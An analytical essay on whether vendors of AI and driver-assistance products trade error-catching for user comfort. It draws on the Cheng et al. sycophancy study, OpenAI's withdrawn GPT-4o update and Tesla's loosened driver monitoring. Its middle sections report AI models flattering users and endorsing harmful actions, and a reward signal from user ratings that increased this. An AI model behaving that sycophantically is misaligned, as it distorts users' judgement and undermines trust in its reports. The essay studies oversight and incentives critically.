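A carmaker that compared monitoring systems might find that drivers notice the most hazards with the system they like least. If the argument about vendors' incentives is right, the carmaker would then sell a different one. Users feel friction every time they use a product, whereas a missed error is rare, may take months to discover and often harms somebody else. A vendor that judges its product by satisfaction and retention (the share of customers who stay) will therefore invest too little in helping users catch errors, even if nobody at the company wants them to miss any.

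A vendor underinvests when it invests less than would be best for everyone affected, including bystanders. Adding friction can nearly always raise the catch rate slightly, so removing a warning isn't by itself a sign of underinvestment.

The argument has five premises:

1. Users pay for friction immediately, but pay for missed errors rarely, late or not at all.
2. They therefore prefer products that ask less of them, even when those products worsen their judgement.
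3. Vendors measure this preference and design their products to suit it.
4. The resulting changes let through errors that do more harm than the friction did.
5. Customers, courts, safety ratings and regulators don't correct the problem.

### What a product test measures

Software companies often decide whether to keep a feature by running an A/B test, in which they give different groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. Suppose the vendor of a coding agent adds a confirmation step for 10,000 users and leaves it out for another 10,000. Each user's agent attempts 1,000 actions a month, and one action in 20,000 would do serious damage. With the step, 50% of these damaging actions are caught, compared with 10% without it.

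Over a month, each group faces 500 dangerous actions. The step cuts the number that get through from 450 to 250, preventing 200 accidents, but each of the 10,000 users has to click through it 1,000 times.

If the annoyance drives away 1% of users, the vendor loses 100 customers. Keeping the step is better for the vendor only if the 200 extra accidents without it would drive away more than 100. That is unlikely if most users don't discover the damage within the month, or if it affects somebody else.

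The vendor might still be right to drop the step. At five seconds a click, the 10,000 users would spend about 13,900 hours on it, or 69 hours for each accident prevented. That is too long if an accident takes an afternoon to repair, but worthwhile if it exposes thousands of patients' medical records. Yet the test could lead the vendor to drop the step in both cases, because the patients are not its customers.

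In car crashes, much of the harm can fall on people other than the driver. None of the three people who died in the two Ford crashes was in the Ford. Drivers do risk their own lives when they stop watching the road, but most such lapses end without a crash, so drivers rarely learn the danger from experience.

### Do users prefer a system that misleads them?

The experiments on friction gave only weak evidence that people dislike the designs that work best. There is better evidence on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

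The comparison with people comes from 3,027 requests for advice, where human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The gap appears to be in percentage points, because the researchers' chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline. That would put the average model at nearly 90%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on whether the poster behaved badly. When the forum had decided against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Given statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

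Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would consider them in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a critical chatbot. The table shows how many points the affirming version moved their answers on a seven-point scale.

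| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
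| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattery changed people's judgement of themselves more than their opinion of the chatbot. In the live chat, the affirming chatbot raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and their intention to return by about 13%. Still, a company with millions of users could easily detect a 13% difference and reward the flattery that produced it.

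People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A vendor therefore can't assume that telling users to be sceptical will protect their judgement.

These results support the premise about users' preferences only indirectly. Participants said that they would return, but nobody observed whether they did. The experiments also had no neutral version, so people may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed praise. (When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval.)

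More importantly, Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice, not the review of an AI's work. Someone who receives flattering advice about a quarrel may never learn that it was wrong, while a programmer who accepts a flattering account of some code may find the bug the following week and blame the agent. Still, people who like hearing that they are right might also like an agent that reports that its work is fine. The experiment on confidence labels gives some support for this, since participants rated confident advice as more useful. But no experiment here tested whether reviewers return more often to an agent that conceals its uncertainty.

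### How user ratings helped to spoil a model

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products, but their experiments studied only users. The most useful evidence about developers is OpenAI's own account of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

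OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

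Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. The company's A/B tests look at ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

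This is direct evidence that a vendor can let user satisfaction override a warning about quality, and a real example of the kind of feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear for coding agents. The account is OpenAI's own, and the company called its diagnosis an early assessment, but companies seldom falsely admit to ignoring their own experts.

The episode also counts against the strongest version of the argument, that vendors always favour comfort, because OpenAI withdrew an update that users had rated highly. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began to withdraw the update the next day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

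But excessive flattery is easy to see, and users could post screenshots of absurd compliments. If an update had instead made ChatGPT's mistakes slightly harder to notice, users could not have complained about the errors they missed, and their ratings might have stayed high.

OpenAI's promised remedy shares some of this weakness. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with errors that users eventually discover, but it does nothing for errors that they never discover or that harm only other people.

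### Tesla's recall

Tesla has a longer record of adjusting friction. Its cars warn drivers who stop paying attention while Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) is on. Drivers call these warnings nagging.

In December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out the evidence. The agency had examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

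Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these frontal crashes. An attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds before in 19. In 135 crashes where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These figures show that Tesla's monitoring was easy to satisfy. Drivers had met its requirements for attention and still failed to react to hazards in plain view, much like the Ford driver in San Antonio whom the car rated attentive. The figures leave out drivers who braked in time, so they can't be used to calculate how often drivers reacted in time.

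NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with Autopilot, which drivers could use very freely. Autopilot also stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed, which encourages drivers to stay involved. When it closed its investigation, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

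Other carmakers sell to similar drivers, who presumably dislike warnings just as much, yet they chose stronger monitoring or more limited automation. So customers' preference for comfort doesn't determine what each manufacturer builds, though it may push all of them in the same direction.

### What the recall changed

Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. The update enlarged the warning text on some models and tightened monitoring near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, as well as just after drivers switched Autopilot on. It also suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. A new option let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two, which was meant to keep them from wrongly believing that the car was still steering. By January 2026, about 99% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly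 Report 23V838* (2026).

In April 2024, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Drivers had to turn on the one-pull option themselves and could turn it off again, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) adds that they could do so while driving. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began.

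Twenty crashes in about four months are weak evidence without the number of miles driven, since even a very good remedy would leave some crashes. The test with a covered camera is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how the warnings worked when the camera could see the driver. NHTSA also noted that Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation, but didn't say whether the change made it stricter or looser.

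### Fewer alerts

Later changes to FSD mostly made supervision less demanding. In 2025, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reported that a new version tolerated more brief glances away from the road, a change not listed in the release notes. The head of Tesla's Autopilot AI work called the change "much needed". According to a MarketBeat transcript (2025), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that July that the company would be less strict about drivers watching the road closely as it became confident about safety in different areas, "because that's been a common complaint".

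Tesla also weakened its penalty for inattention. A driver who ignores warnings receives a strike, and after several strikes the car disables the system until they expire. Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) reports that a strike now lasts 3.5 days instead of seven. This appears to shorten the one-week suspension that Tesla introduced as part of the recall.

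In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost ready to let people text while driving, "because that's really what people want to do". In December he said that the latest version already allowed it in some traffic, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text while driving* (Rogelberg, 2025). Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and Tesla told drivers in its own manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the IIHS, objected that safety assessments of a system that depends on an attentive driver no longer apply if the driver is allowed to text.

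Musk's pay plan, worth up to $1 trillion, also gives him a personal reason to care about what annoys subscribers, because it includes a target of 10 million active FSD subscriptions. But another target in the plan is 1 million robotaxis, which gives him a reason to make the system itself reliable, since a robotaxi has no driver to catch its errors or take the blame for them.

Version 14.3.3, released in May 2026, reduced the alerts again. Musk confirmed that Tesla had designed it to nag drivers significantly less, according to the enthusiast site Teslarati. The Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD Now Nags Less, And That Has Safety Critics Worried* describes the concern this change caused. A Teslarati writer used a phone for 80 seconds, long enough to travel 1.3 miles at 60 mph, without receiving an alert.

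Fewer alerts do not necessarily mean weaker supervision. According to the release notes described in Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026), the update tracks drivers' gaze more accurately. If the system no longer flagged a glance at a mirror as distraction, it would produce fewer false alarms. Better tracking can't easily explain the 80 seconds on a phone, but that figure comes from one person's informal test.

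### Musk's safety argument

Musk argues that strict alerts can make driving more dangerous. On an earnings call reported in *Elon Musk claims full self driving is so advanced* (Gerut, 2025), he said that drivers avoid the alerts by switching to manual driving and steering with their knees while they read their messages. He considered this much less safe than leaving the self-driving system on.

This could be true, depending on how people respond to looser rules. Suppose a driver texts for 10 minutes a week while steering with a knee, and each minute is four times as dangerous as a minute of texting with FSD on. If the driver moves all of this texting to FSD, the danger falls by three-quarters. If the driver also texts more because the car allows it, the benefit shrinks, and above 40 minutes a week the driver is in more danger than under the strict alerts. Musk gave no figures for either kind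 of texting.

Tesla could test whether stricter alerts cause the harm Musk describes by randomly assigning cars stricter or looser alerts. It would have to count crashes with the system off as well as on, because that harm occurs during manual driving. It would also have to record how often drivers switch the system off after an alert and back on soon afterwards.

Tesla does publish evidence on overall safety. Its *Article 39*, which supports its request for exemptions from European vehicle rules, reports that cars using FSD triggered automatic emergency braking 74–84% less often than Teslas driven by hand. In a letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Edward Markey called the company's safety statistics misleading and incomplete (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Even if the figures are sound, they measure how FSD and its drivers perform together, not how many of FSD's errors the drivers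 catch.

### Sleeping drivers

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos found by NBC News, 17 of them from that year. The videos appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Some drivers told NBC they had evaded the driver-monitoring camera by covering it or wearing sunglasses, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026).

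If the videos are genuine, they show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. People choose what to film and post, and some may have pretended to sleep. The videos also do not show that Tesla's looser alerts caused the problem, since many of the videos are from earlier years. Tesla did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

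Krishnamoorthi's complaint about Tesla's messages bears more directly on incentives. Some cars reportedly displayed "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" when they detected a tired driver. A drowsy driver cannot supervise well, so the message promoted the product when the customer was least able to use it as intended. Advising the driver to stop and rest would be safer, even if, as Tesla might argue, a drowsy person is safer with FSD than without it.

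Musk's statement supports the premise that vendors respond to complaints about friction. The record doesn't establish that the changes did more harm than good, because nobody outside Tesla has published how many hazards drivers missed before and after each update.

### Why vendors might still invest in catching errors

A vendor has good commercial reasons to care about errors. Customers leave a product that embarrasses them, and news of one disaster can reach thousands of people who never experienced it. The A/B test example left out the effect of such news. If news of each month's 200 extra accidents also led 100 potential customers to buy from a competitor, the vendor would gain nothing by dropping the confirmation step.

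Business buyers can also detect differences in safety that individual users can't. At the error rate in the example, one programmer's agent would attempt a seriously damaging action about once every 20 months. A company with 2,000 programmers would face about 100 such attempts a month, of which 90 would get through without the confirmation step and 50 with it. The company would probably notice the difference, and since it owns the databases that the agents delete, it has reason to pay for the safer version.

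This works less well when the buyer's customers bear the damage, or when the buyer never records it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may not learn which cancers its doctors and the system both missed. Buyers also need comparable figures from competing vendors, but catch rates measured with human reviewers are scarce.

Another objection is that comfort and safety often improve together. Claude Code's new default replaced most permission prompts with a classifier that had stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers had. A vendor that wanted only to please its users could have made the same choice. In such cases, a rule that kept the prompts to preserve human oversight would make the product more annoying and less safe.

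The argument about incentives therefore applies mainly to checks that take effort and prevent harm the user doesn't see. It doesn't apply to false alarms, which the vendor and the public have the same reason to remove, or to conspicuous failures such as GPT-4o's flattery. Vendors have the least reason to preserve a check that catches subtle errors, interrupts users often and mostly protects strangers.

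### Liability

Courts can make a vendor pay for harm to bystanders. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot had looked down for a dropped phone. His car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle, and badly injured her companion. The jury valued the harm at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay its 33% share plus $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. Tesla said it would appeal.

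Without punitive damages, Tesla would have paid for only a third of the harm, because the inattentive driver was responsible for the rest. Punitive damages raised its bill to nearly twice the harm. But vendors don't pay in every case. If a vendor paid twice the harm in one serious case out of ten and nothing in the others, it would pay for only a fifth of the total harm and have a correspondingly weak incentive to prevent errors.

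Liability is also slow. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed its alerts several times by then. The month after the verdict, Tesla halved how long a strike lasts, and it released version 14.3.3 the following spring. Tesla might have loosened the alerts even more without the verdict, but the threat of damages evidently didn't stop it from loosening them.

For other AI products, causation may be harder to prove. A car records its speed, its braking and sometimes its driver's gaze. But if a manager hires the wrong person or a doctor misses a diagnosis after reading an AI's confident summary, the victim may not know that an AI was involved.

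### Safety ratings

Ratings address the source of the problem by showing customers a difference they would seldom notice in use. Euro NCAP's requirements cover the glances and the raised phone that Ford's monitoring missed, so a carmaker that wants the top score has to accept more friction.

The IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024. Of the first 14 systems, it rated 11 poor, including Autopilot, FSD and Ford's BlueCruise. Two were marginal and one was acceptable. This suggests NHTSA's "industry outlier" was the worst example of a common weakness. The timing also fits the argument about incentives, since carmakers had sold these systems for years before anyone graded how well they kept drivers involved.

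A rating applies only to the software that the testers used, and a manufacturer can loosen its alerts overnight. Raters could tie each score to a software version and withdraw it when the manufacturer changes the monitoring. They would also need to test whether drivers notice hazards, because drivers can learn to dismiss warnings even when the car gives every required one.

Coding agents have no established equivalent. A rating organisation could hire programmers, plant dangerous commands in their sessions as Anthropic did, and publish each product's catch rate and false rejections. It should report results for the person and software together, so that a vendor could score well either by improving human review or by replacing it with something better.

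### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring vendors to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

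The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

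Once Article 14 applies, it will cover only some of the products discussed here. It will often cover diagnostic software, because such software is regulated as a medical product. A general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, and the EU regulates driver assistance mainly through separate vehicle rules.

The wording also allows measures that satisfy the law but achieve little. Skitka's students knew that their aid was imperfect and still missed events, so a notice about automation bias could inform overseers without helping them catch more errors. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Technical standards or regulators could require vendors to test their interfaces with planted errors and representative users. Vendors would then have to show that people can find the system's mistakes, and providing a stop button wouldn't be enough.

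### The tests that vendors don't publish

Vendors probably hold the most important evidence on incentives in their own records. A company that sells an AI agent can see how many people cancel after it adds a prompt, and Tesla can compare alerts per mile with FSD subscriptions. No vendor mentioned here has published an experiment that reports how the same change in friction affected both retention and the catch rate. Anthropic's tester study measured catches but not retention, and OpenAI's A/B test measured what users liked but not whether they made better decisions.

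Such experiments could refute the argument. If users stayed just as long with a design that helped them catch more errors, vendors would have no commercial reason to avoid it. If users did leave, a vendor's repeated decisions to keep the safer design despite losing users would be evidence against the argument, while repeated decisions to drop it would be strong evidence in favour.

Published examples can't show what vendors usually do. Companies have reasons to announce changes that improved both comfort and safety and to keep quiet about trade-offs, while critics look for failures.

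A regulator could ask a vendor for the full record of its tests. NHTSA's May 2024 letter to Tesla is a close precedent. The agency requested weekly counts of warnings, the miles driven with and without the recall remedy, the reasons for each later change and any estimate of how many crashes a change would prevent. For an AI agent, the equivalent request would cover every warning, prompt or monitoring rule the vendor tested over a set period, whether or not the vendor adopted it, and its effect on retention, complaints and the detection of planted errors.
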